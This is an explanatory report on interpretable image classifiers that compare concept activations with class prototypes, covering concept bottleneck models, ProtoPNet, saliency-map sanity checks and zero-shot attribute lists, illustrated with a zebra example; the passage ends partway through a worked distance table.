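# Prototype classifiers built on concept activations

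## Concepts, concept activations and prototypes

A prototype classifier built on concept activations is a machine-learning model, most often for images, that scores an input on a list of *concepts*, which are properties that people can name and check, such as "striped" or "has hooves". It then compares those scores with *prototypes*, which are stored descriptions of typical class members, and predicts the class whose prototype fits best. Every entry in a prototype has a name, so a person can read the prototype as a rule for the class, which is not possible with the millions of unnamed numbers inside an ordinary deep network.

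The score for one concept is its *concept activation*, usually a number between 0 and 1. The full list of scores for one input is its *concept vector*. Suppose a model has to tell zebras, horses and tigers apart using five concepts, and someone photographs a zebra in tall grass that covers most of its feet. With invented numbers, the case looks like this:

| | striped | has hooves | has a mane | orange fur | has paws |
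|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Horse | no | yes | yes | sometimes | no |
| Tiger | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| The photograph | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The score on hooves is low because of the grass. The "sometimes" is there because a chestnut horse is close to orange, so fur colour is weak evidence of whether an animal is a horse.

### The two-step model and how to train it

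The two-step design dates back at least to 2009, when researchers tried it on faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon beat it on accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it with a method that works on any neural network. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty when a unit's value differs from the human label for its concept. The network up to and including that layer is the concept predictor, *g*, and the rest, *f*, turns the concept vector into a class. The whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). It is called a "bottleneck" because *f* receives nothing about the input *x* except the concept values.

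Some designers add a side channel, a direct route from the image to the class, to make up for concepts missing from the list. Koh and colleagues point out that a person can then no longer correct one concept in isolation, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept.

They tested the method on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The bird labels were noisy, so they replaced each label with the majority vote within the species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. As a result, each species has exactly one concept vector in the training data, which is effectively a class prototype.

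There are three ways to train the two parts, and they differ in what *f* sees while it learns.

- In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the human concept labels from images, and *f* learns to predict the class from the human labels themselves. Only at test time does *f* receive the output of *g*.
- In *sequential* training, *g* learns in the same way and then stays fixed, while *f* learns from the scores that *g* produces.
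- In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error. As λ shrinks towards zero the model turns into an ordinary network. As λ grows, it approaches the sequential version.

On the birds, independent and sequential training gave error rates of 24.0 and 24.3 per cent. Joint training gave 19.9 per cent, close to the 17.5 per cent of an ordinary network. On the x-rays, all three bottleneck versions had a slightly lower average error than the ordinary network.

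The ranking changes with *concept intervention*, which means correcting a concept activation by hand and letting the model predict again. For example, a radiologist might see that what the model scored as a bone spur is only an image artefact. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its *f* had learned from true concept values, which are what corrections supply. In one joint model with a very small λ, corrections made the predictions slightly worse. Koh and colleagues attributed this to concept scores that no longer matched the true concepts. A related concern about joint training is *leakage*, where concept activations carry information about the class beyond the concept they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021)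 reported signs of it.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) chose sequential training, which they regard as a compromise, for a classifier with one concept prototype per class. The second step trains on the same kind of imperfect concept scores that the classifier receives in use, and the class labels do not influence how the concepts are learned.

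### Hard and soft concepts

A *soft* model passes the concept activations on as fractions, while a *hard* model passes on only zeros and ones. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) sets the threshold at 0.5, which turns the zebra photograph's activations from (0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) into (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). Rounding the activation for hooves from 0.4 to 0 loses the information that the model was nearly undecided about them. But the class prediction now depends only on which concepts count as present, which leaves much less room for leakage.

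Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, makes a model hard without rounding. The hard model is trained on an average over binary vectors, each weighted by its probability, so a 0.4 for hooves still has some influence. In Park's runs, the hard model reached 67.3 per cent accuracy on the birds and the soft one 67.5, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the hard model reached 38.0 per cent and the soft one 39.3.

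For the sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues passed on the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to the range from 0 to 1. To correct a concept, they had to substitute the 5th or 95th percentile of the scores seen in training, because "present" has no fixed value on an unbounded scale. When they fed probabilities to *f* instead, the joint model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, but corrections worked better. The bounded scale is the natural choice for a prototype made of zeros and ones, because the scores and the prototype then use the same units.

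### Two meanings of "concept activation vector"

"Concept activation vector" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for a direction inside a trained network. Zhang and colleagues use it for the list of scores that one image receives, like the bottom row of the zebra table.

To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. In this method, the concept activation vector is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Some of the experiments used as few as 30 images for a concept.

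TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how the network's score for a class responds when a layer's activations move slightly in a concept's direction. If *v* is the direction and *h* is the score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, the sensitivity is the directional derivative ∇*h* · *v*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this derivative is positive. Any set of photographs will yield a direction, even if it is meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from the 0.5 expected by chance.

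A *concept vector* lists an input's scores, with one entry for each concept. A *concept direction* is a vector that belongs to a single concept and has one entry for each unit in a layer.

Measuring how closely a network's activations for an image align with a concept direction gives a score for that concept, so even a network that was never trained on concepts can supply concept activations. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. Scores obtained this way tend to be less accurate than those from a network trained to predict concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict bird concepts from an ordinary network's activations, they got about 9 per cent of concept values wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

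### Prototypes in psychology

This field took the word "prototype" from research on how people categorise. An older tradition in philosophy and psychology held that a category is defined by a set of features that all its members share and nothing else has. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested this by asking 400 students to list attributes of everyday things. The study used six categories of 20 items each, and the items in furniture ranged from chair, which people rate as highly typical, to telephone. In four of the categories only one attribute held for all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Some of these shared attributes still couldn't define their category, because an attribute like "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things.

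The members of each category had overlapping attributes. Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then summed the weights of each item's attributes. Items with high totals were largely the ones that people had rated as typical. Further experiments showed that typical members also share few attributes with neighbouring categories. The zebra table has some of this structure. Tigers also have stripes, and horses have hooves and manes, so it takes the combination of concepts to identify a zebra.

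In *Principles of Categorization*, Eleanor Rosch uses "prototypes" to mean the clearest cases of a category, as measured by people's judgments. Those judgments are very consistent, even for categories whose boundaries people dispute. They also match how people behave. People are faster to confirm that something belongs to a category when it is a typical member, and children learn typical members earlier. The difference also appears in English, where one can say that a penguin is "technically" a bird, but it would be odd to say so of a robin.

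Rosch called "a prototype" a "convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of degree, and warned that such findings do not amount to a theory of how the mind stores or processes categories. Exemplar theory, a rival account, holds that people compare new things with many remembered instances and keep no summary. Zhang and colleagues cite prototype theory in support of their classifier, on the grounds that people recognise categories by whether salient features are present or absent, without computing the exact contribution of each. The psychology supports the idea that typicality is real and tracks shared attributes, but it does not show that people store one list of features per category, so a model that stores such a list goes beyond what Rosch claimed.

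Another caution for concept lists in her chapter is that some of the attributes people named made sense only to someone who already knew the category. For example, a piano is "large" for furniture, but not compared with a building.

### Prototypes as points that divide a space

In machine learning the idea becomes a procedure. *Nearest-prototype classification* stores one or more points for each class and gives a new input *x* the class of the closest one:

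predicted class = the *j* for which *d*(*x*, *p*ⱼ) is smallest,

where *p*ⱼ is the prototype of class *j* and *d* is a measure of distance. In the simplest version the prototype is the average of the class's training examples. It can also be a real example, or a point that the model learns.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (2004), in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, connected this procedure to the psychology. A *conceptual space* has an axis for each quality in which things can resemble one another, such as pitch, weight or brightness, and the closer two things lie, the more similar they are. Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept occupies a *convex* region of such a space, so if two shades both count as red, every shade between them does too. Typical members then lie near the middle of the region. Conversely, assigning every point to the nearest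 of a few prototypes divides the space into convex regions, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation.

Whether a prototype's region is convex depends on the distance measure. With ordinary straight-line distance, the boundary between two prototypes is always flat, and flat boundaries enclose convex regions. With Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, Gärdenfors and Williams note in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* that the regions need not be convex. Only the straight path from a prototype to any member of its region is guaranteed to stay inside the region. Zhang and colleagues use Manhattan distance but still get convex regions, because their concept activations lie between 0 and 1 and their finished prototypes contain only zeros and ones. A concept with activation *c* therefore adds either *c* or 1 − *c* to the distance. Both are linear in *c*,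 so the boundaries are flat.

Researchers disagree about whether human concepts are convex. In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández Conde argues that combining convex properties can produce a region that is not convex, and that the theory of conceptual spaces should adopt a weaker requirement. A prototype classifier does not require an answer, because its distance rule determines its regions.

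For Gärdenfors, a prototype is normally a *partial* vector, with values only for the qualities that matter to the concept. The prototypical bird has a general shape but presumably no particular colour or age. The prototypical horse in the zebra example would likewise have no value for fur colour, but a list that allows only 0 or 1 cannot leave a value blank.

### Prototypes of concepts and prototypes over concepts

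Here, a *concept prototype* describes a class, or a subgroup of one, by the concepts its members tend to show. For example, it might describe a zebra as striped, hooved and maned. Zhang and colleagues give a medical example, describing melanoma by a list of skin features that includes streaks, blotches and a blue-white veil. The term could also mean an example of a single concept, such as a patch of zebra hide that shows what a model counts as "striped", but this report calls that a *visual prototype of a concept*.

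A concept prototype need not correspond to a labelled class. Park addresses a weakness of the standard bottleneck model, which treats concepts as independent of one another given the image. If someone corrects the score for hooves in a zebra image from 0.4 to 1, the score for paws stays at 0.2, although an animal with hooves has no paws. Park's model therefore learns typical combinations of concepts, such as "black wings and a black body", which Park calls *concept profiles* and which are not defined by class labels. A correction shifts weight towards the profiles that agree with it, and the scores for the remaining concepts change accordingly. In Park's example with faces, earrings make a necklace more likely because both tend to go with a dressed-up appearance.

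A list such as "striped, hooved, maned" gives the concepts the model associates with a zebra, but it doesn't show which pixels gave a photograph its score of 0.9 for stripes. To see that, a person needs examples, which visual prototypes provide.

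## Why build prototypes from concepts rather than from images

Most explanations of image classifiers are images, such as heat maps laid over the input or training examples that the model treats as typical. Both take less work to set up than a list of concepts, so the case for concept prototypes depends on what these images leave out.

### What a saliency map shows

A *saliency map* rates each pixel of one input by how much it matters to the prediction. The simplest version is the gradient. If *S*(*x*) is the network's score for "zebra", the map is ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods modify this calculation. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, which makes the map look cleaner. *GradCAM*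 uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, so it highlights regions rather than single pixels.

For a photograph of a zebra, a good saliency map would highlight the animal's flank. But the stripes, the black-and-white colouring and the outline of the body all occupy those pixels, and the map doesn't show which of them the network responded to. It also covers only one photograph, so someone who wants to know how the model recognises zebras in general has to look at many maps and guess what they have in common. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes the advantage of concepts as understanding "what the model sees" and not just "where it is looking".

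### The sanity checks of 2018

A more basic worry is that some maps hardly depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

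Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because randomising the weights barely changed their maps. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the signs of the values, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, were scrambled almost at once.

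Later work weakened these verdicts. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that the test images mostly contained a single centred object. Even a random network may highlight that object, and if a correct map should highlight it too, the maps from the random and trained networks will agree however good the method is. They built tasks without this problem, such as labelling a pair of small photographs (an espresso and a baboon, for example) when only one determines the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant photograph and passed.

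In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that the test is flawed because it gives better scores to maps that change, so pure noise scores very well. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers should leave a faithful map partly intact, because those layers can't make a stretch of grass or water relevant again once the lower layers have discarded it. When they instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, which reverses the 2018 ranking.

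Researchers still run the checks but draw weaker conclusions from them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing as necessary but not sufficient. The 2018 results therefore don't show that saliency maps in general are insensitive to the model. The better argument for concepts is that even a perfectly faithful map shows only a location, so a person has to guess which property at that location matters to the model.

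### Prototypes that are whole images

A prototype can add some of the missing information, because it gives the person something to compare the input with. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network that classifies handwritten digits using prototypes. An encoder compresses each 784-pixel image into a code of 40 numbers, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The network also learns 15 prototypes, which are points in the same 40-dimensional space. It scores each class with a weighted sum of the squared distances from the digit's code to all the prototypes.

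The decoder can turn a prototype into a picture because prototypes and codes share a space. Two terms in the training objective help make these pictures realistic. One pulls every prototype towards at least one training example, and the other pulls every training example towards at least one prototype. The network got 99.22 per cent of test digits right, compared with 99.23 per cent for an ordinary network of similar size.

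*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the method's decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. A whole-image prototype also can't show which part of a bird the comparison depends on. The paper's own network, ProtoPNet ("prototypical part network"), has no decoder and uses patches of real training images as prototypes.

### How ProtoPNet works

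ProtoPNet classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps.

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector *z* of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one patch.
2. The model stores ten part prototypes for each species, and each prototype *p* is a vector of the same length. For every prototype and every cell, the model computes the squared distance *d*² = ‖*z* − *p*‖² and converts it into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1)/(*d*² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The closer the two vectors are, the higher the similarity.
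3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity in the grid. This measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph.
4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives a score for each species.

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 to a prototypical wing. A person can read the result as a score sheet that lists each pair of patches with its points.

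Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each training image has some patch close to a prototype of its own species and no patch close to a prototype of another. The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species. Users can then treat the displayed patch as the prototype, because the model computes with that patch's own vector. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the predicted species scored far enough above the others.

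The last stage tunes the weights in the final sum. A prototype's weight for species other than its own starts at −0.5, and training pushes it towards zero so that the model relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it is not that one". A concept prototype, by contrast, includes absent features in its description. The zebra's entry for paws is "no", so a photograph with a high activation for paws fits the prototype less well.

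ProtoPNet needs only species labels, not labels for parts or concepts, although the main experiments used photographs cropped to the bird. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1 to 80.2 per cent, depending on which standard network supplied the convolutional layers. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without prototypes, and it was higher for two of the six networks.

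### Where part prototypes stand now

Many later models build on ProtoPNet. ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool let several classes share a prototype, and PIP-Net uses self-supervised training to make each prototype match the same part consistently. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) asked whether the reported gains in accuracy came from the new designs. They replaced the distance in the original ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, which compares vectors by the angle between them, and systematically tuned the training settings. The resulting model beat the best published part-prototype results on the bird photographs for two of six base networks and was competitive on the others.

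Repetition among prototypes is harder to fix. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) observed that several prototypes of one class often match the same part. In their example, three of the four most active prototypes covered overlapping regions near a bird's wing, and the explanation left out the legs and tail. To avoid this, they use features from a large pretrained vision network to group the patches of each class into clusters of roughly equal size, and take the average of each cluster as a prototype.

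Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, fix the prototypes before training begins. Every class gets five directions, all at right angles to one another and to those of other classes, and the network learns to line up image parts with them. This removes the separate training stages and the extra penalties that earlier models needed to keep prototypes apart. Their comparison on five standard datasets includes these accuracies, in per cent:

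| | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ConvNeXt-Tiny) | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds is the same as Chen and colleagues reported with ResNet-34, an older network, so part of its deficit may come from the base network rather than the prototypes. Either way, accuracy is no longer a good reason to prefer concepts to patches.

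### When a person and a network see different similarities

ProtoPNet's explanations show two patches side by side so that a person can see the resemblance. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this explains something only if the patches look similar to the person for the same reasons that the network scores them as similar. If the reasons differ, the person would have to look at the vectors from which the network computes similarity, which nobody can interpret. They therefore require that patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and that patches that look similar to a person also receive a high similarity score. They then ran an experiment to challenge each requirement, using the bird photographs.

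They attacked the first by looking for noise that would move a match to an absurd place. They started with a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype that matched it sensibly, such as a head to a head. An optimisation procedure then altered the relevant patches to raise the prototype's similarity to the bird's stomach and lower its similarity to the head, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered photograph looked the same to a person and the predicted species was still right, but the explanation now matched a prototypical head to a stomach.

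They tested this on 200 photographs, trying the five strongest prototypes for each and counting a success if at least one moved. The success rate was 99.5 per cent for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent for one based on ResNet-34. Training on deliberately perturbed images cut these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for the ResNet-18 model and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for the ResNet-34 model.

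Hoffmann and colleagues tested the other direction without an attacker. They picked half of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. After training on this mixture, the network rated compressed test photographs of those species as highly similar to sensible-looking prototypes. When it was given uncompressed versions of the same photographs, the similarities dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2 per cent when the test photographs had the same compression as in training, and 44.8 per cent when none were compressed.

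The network had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. Its explanations showed one bird's head next to another's but didn't indicate that compression mattered. Compressing random photographs of all species during training made the similarities steadier but didn't fully solve the problem.

The JPEG result is the more worrying of the two because differences in file format or equipment can enter a dataset by accident, for example when the images come from several hospitals. Crafted noise has to be added deliberately, and neural networks in general are already known to be vulnerable to it. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a "call for caution" and don't dispute that part prototypes are useful. They note that a person easily spots a bad match in bird images, but that one could go unnoticed in medical imaging.

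Neither experiment by itself shows that concepts are better, because a concept predictor is also a neural network, and noise or compression could change its activations too. Names do make some errors easier to catch. If the activation for hooves is 0.9 and the animal plainly has paws, anyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell by looking whether the similarity between two wings should be 4.392. However, an activation can be correct for the wrong reason. If every zebra photograph in the training set were compressed, the activation for "striped" might depend partly on compression, and a reader could not tell that from the name, just as they could not tell it from an image patch.

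### Showing several patches for each prototype

Even when a person and a network agree that two patches are similar, the pair alone doesn't show which property the patches share. In *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring how much general characteristics such as colour or texture matter to each prototype. This narrows the possibilities, but a person who learns that texture matters still doesn't know which texture.

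*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows many patches for each prototype instead of one. In its method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the network's internal space, whereas in ProtoPNet it is a single point. Every patch whose vector falls inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so all the training patches inside it illustrate the prototype equally well and the method needs no projection. The training objective pulls patches towards the balls and penalises large radii. After training, the method discards any ball that contains no training patch.

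The radius matters a good deal. In one series of runs with a starting radius of 4.0, only about 61 of 202 prototypes had any patches, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent. At 4.5, about 188 had patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2 per cent. Balls that are too large include patches with little in common. With suitable settings, accuracy was close to that of the original models.

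Displaying several patches for a prototype can clarify what it represents. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed one patch with a red throat, which suggests that the red colour was the evidence. The ProtoConcepts version displayed several patches, some with grey throats, so the prototype seemed to represent something broader, the grey head and its transition to a white breast. In a small user study, people correctly guessed the model's prediction more often from ProtoConcepts explanations than from ProtoPNet's.

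This method addresses ambiguity, but it would not have exposed the JPEG clue, because a set of compressed heads still looks like a set of heads. Viewers must also name the property themselves, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation because two people may see different properties in the same patches.

### The argument for named concepts

Debot and colleagues take the further step of building prototypes out of names. Their model stores logical rules over concepts and treats each rule as a prototype. Their reason for preferring this to pixels can be set out in three lines:

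1. A prototype made of pixels can be unclear to the person looking at it.
2. Named concepts are clear.
3. So a prototype made of named concepts is clear.

**Pixels can be unclear.** The evidence from Hoffmann and from Ma and their colleagues supports this, but the problem isn't quite the "strange pattern of pixels" that Debot and colleagues describe. That phrase fits a badly decoded whole-image prototype. Projection ensures that a ProtoPNet prototype is a recognisable piece of a real photograph, but it can still be unclear which property of that piece counts. Many pixel prototypes are clear, however. A patch of zebra hide shown next to another patch of zebra hide, for example, is easy to understand.

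The argument that named concepts are clear depends on the assumption that each activation tracks its concept's name. The meaning of "striped" is clear, but the prototype is compared with a number that a neural network produced, such as 0.9, and "striped" describes that number only if the assumption holds. Leakage is one known way for it to fail. Some concept names are also vague, and the labels people assign can be noisy, as the bird labels were.

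A short list of clear concepts usually makes a clear prototype. With a list of 112 bird concepts, a person may understand every entry and still not see what sets the species apart. A readable prototype may also explain little about the decision. In Debot and colleagues' model, a neural network picks the rule that applies to each input. They prove that the network could produce any prediction by choosing among three trivial rules: one that always holds, one that requires every concept and one that forbids them all. Those rules would be easy to read but would not explain the prediction. They accept that the model is only as interpretable as the rules it learns, so they train the rules to resemble typical inputs.

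If the activations track the concepts they are named after, and the prototype really drives the prediction, a concept prototype shows which property mattered, which neither a saliency map nor a patch can do alone. People can also check general requirements before anyone uses the model. Debot and colleagues give the example of never predicting "apple" when the concept "blue" is active. The pixel version would be a requirement about the number of red pixels, which would be of little use to check.

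### What concepts cost and what they miss

Someone has to choose the concepts and, in the standard method, label the training images with them. This took 112 labels per bird photograph, whereas ProtoPNet needed one. In medicine, experts have to do the labeling.

A list of concepts can also be too coarse. Grévy's zebra has narrower stripes than the plains zebra, but both get "yes" for "striped", so the five concepts in the zebra example don't distinguish them. An image patch of the hide would show the difference even if nobody had thought of stripe width. Some features can't be listed because they have no name. Ma and colleagues mention types of breast tissue in mammograms that are hard to describe and that radiologists have no term for.

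Patches can also reveal unwanted evidence. Chen and colleagues found that some ProtoPNet prototypes were pieces of background and could remove them automatically. A concept list that contains only properties of animals has no entry for the grass behind them, so it would not show that a model relies on the grass.

Recent work has strengthened the case for features without names. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) learns a dictionary of 1,024 object parts from a pretrained vision network, without class labels or text. It describes an image with at most 16 of these parts and assigns each location to exactly one of them. A separate code records how each part looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a simple classifier using this description reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 83.4 per cent for the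 original network. The models in the comparison that take concepts from language lost 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points relative to their own base networks.

However, much of that accuracy depends on the codes for appearance, and it fell by 12.2 points without them. The codes have no names, so a person has to look at example images to work out what each one stands for, which is the task named concepts are meant to remove.

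## A class prototype as a list of expected concepts

The simplest concept prototype is a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every concept that a typical member of the class shows. Researchers were already classifying images with rows like this in 2009, but to recognise classes for which they had no training images rather than to make models readable.

### Attribute lists in zero-shot learning

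Recognizing a class without any training examples of it is called *zero-shot learning*. For example, a person can describe a zebra as striped, with hooves and a mane. A model trained without photographs of zebras can match this description to a photograph of one if it has learned about stripes from tigers and about hooves from horses.

In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) described each of 50 kinds of animal by a list of 85 attributes ("attribute" is the older word for a concept). The lists came from a table by Osherson and colleagues of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. The dataset contains 30,475 photographs, according to its download page, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (Institute of Science and Technology Austria, 2009).

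Their main method, *direct attribute prediction*, first trains one classifier per attribute, using only the animals that have training photographs. For the second step, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, give this rule: choose the class with the largest value of

∏ₘ *p*(*a*ₘ | *x*) / *p*(*a*ₘ),

where *a*ₘ is the yes or no that the class's list gives for attribute *m*. The numerator is the probability that photograph *x* has that value. The denominator is how common the value is among the training classes, so a match on an unusual attribute counts for more.

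The zebra photograph from earlier scored 0.9 on stripes, 0.4 on hooves, 0.8 on mane, 0.1 on orange fur and 0.2 on paws. If each attribute occurs in half of the training classes, the denominators are the same for every class. The zebra's product is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.21. The horse's is 0.023, counting its "sometimes" for orange fur as a no, and the tiger's is 0.002.

Gao (2016) reports in course slides that the method was right 40.5 per cent of the time on ten animals it had never seen. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and an ordinary classifier trained on photographs of the animals was right 65.9 per cent of the time. Gao also points out that people assigned the attributes to whole classes rather than single images. This saves a lot of labelling, but a photograph of a zebra in tall grass counts as a training example of hooves even if none are visible.

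In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, published the same year, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues described a version that matches by distance. Their example uses five yes-or-no questions about an animal: whether it is furry, has a tail, can breathe underwater, eats meat and moves slowly. The "prototypical concept of dog" is the list of answers {1, 1, 0, 1, 0}. The model predicts the answers for a new input and then picks the class whose list is closest.

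They applied this to brain scans. Nine people each thought about 60 everyday things, such as a bear or a screwdriver, and a regression model used the scans to predict the answers to 218 questions about each thing. When the model chose between two words that were both missing from its training data, it was right 80.9 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Lists built from word statistics instead of human answers gave 69.7 per cent.

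Palatucci and colleagues also analysed how many wrong answers such a system can tolerate, and found that it tolerates more when a class is far from its neighbours. If two lists differ in six places, the model has to get at least three of those six wrong before it can confuse them, but if they differ in only one place, a single mistake is enough. Bird species are a hard case because many of them look alike, so their lists differ in few places.

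Two-step methods later lost ground in zero-shot learning. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues (2015), in *Label-Embedding for Image Classification*, objected that direct attribute prediction trains its classifiers to predict attributes rather than classes, and that it treats correlated attributes as independent. They instead learned a matrix *W* that scores how well an image fits a class's attribute list, and trained it only to rank the right class first. Xian and colleagues found by 2017 that methods of this kind dominated the field. But this training doesn't keep the intermediate numbers close to the attributes they stand for, so a person can't read them as "striped, 0.9". Concept bottleneck models went back to two steps because their intermediate numbers must be readable.

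Researchers kept using the lists throughout. For the bird photographs, *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) describes averaging 312 yes-or-no attributes over each species' images to get "semantic class prototypes".

### One learned prototype per class

Zhang and colleagues use the same 312 attributes, but their *class-level prototype classifier* learns its lists from data. It has one prototype per class, with a 1 or a 0 for every concept. To classify an image, it computes the Manhattan distance between the concept vector *c* and each prototype *p*,

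*d*(*c*, *p*) = Σₖ |*c*ₖ − *p*ₖ|,

and predicts the class with the smallest distance. With the lists from the zebra example, the photograph is at distance 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2 from the zebra, 2.0 from the horse and 3.0 from the tiger.

Because training is sequential, only the prototypes are left to learn at this stage. Gradient-based training requires values that can change gradually, so each entry is a fraction during training instead of a one or a zero. The fraction is produced by passing an unrestricted number *w* through the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training objective has three parts.

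For each training image, the main part of the loss is the distance to the prototype of its true class minus the average distance to the other prototypes. For the zebra photograph, this would be 1.2 − (2.0 + 3.0)/2 = −1.3. Training minimizes this value, which pulls the correct prototype towards the image and pushes the others away.

The second part is a sparsity penalty, the sum of all the entries of all the prototypes, which is meant to keep the lists short. The third is a binarisation penalty, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all entries. An entry of 0.5 adds 0.25 to this penalty, an entry of 0.9 adds 0.09, and an entry of 0 or 1 adds nothing. Two weights, tuned on validation data, set the strength of the penalties. After training, every entry of at least 0.5 becomes 1 and the rest become 0. The binarisation penalty pushes entries towards 0 or 1 during training, so that this rounding changes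 the prototypes less.

The interaction of these three parts determines which concepts end up in a prototype, and a learned list may not match the one a zoologist would write.

### Splitting the distance by concept

Because the distance is a sum over concepts, anyone can see how much each concept added. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an image, eight concepts and the closest prototype:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₇ | c₈ |
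|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Added distance | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

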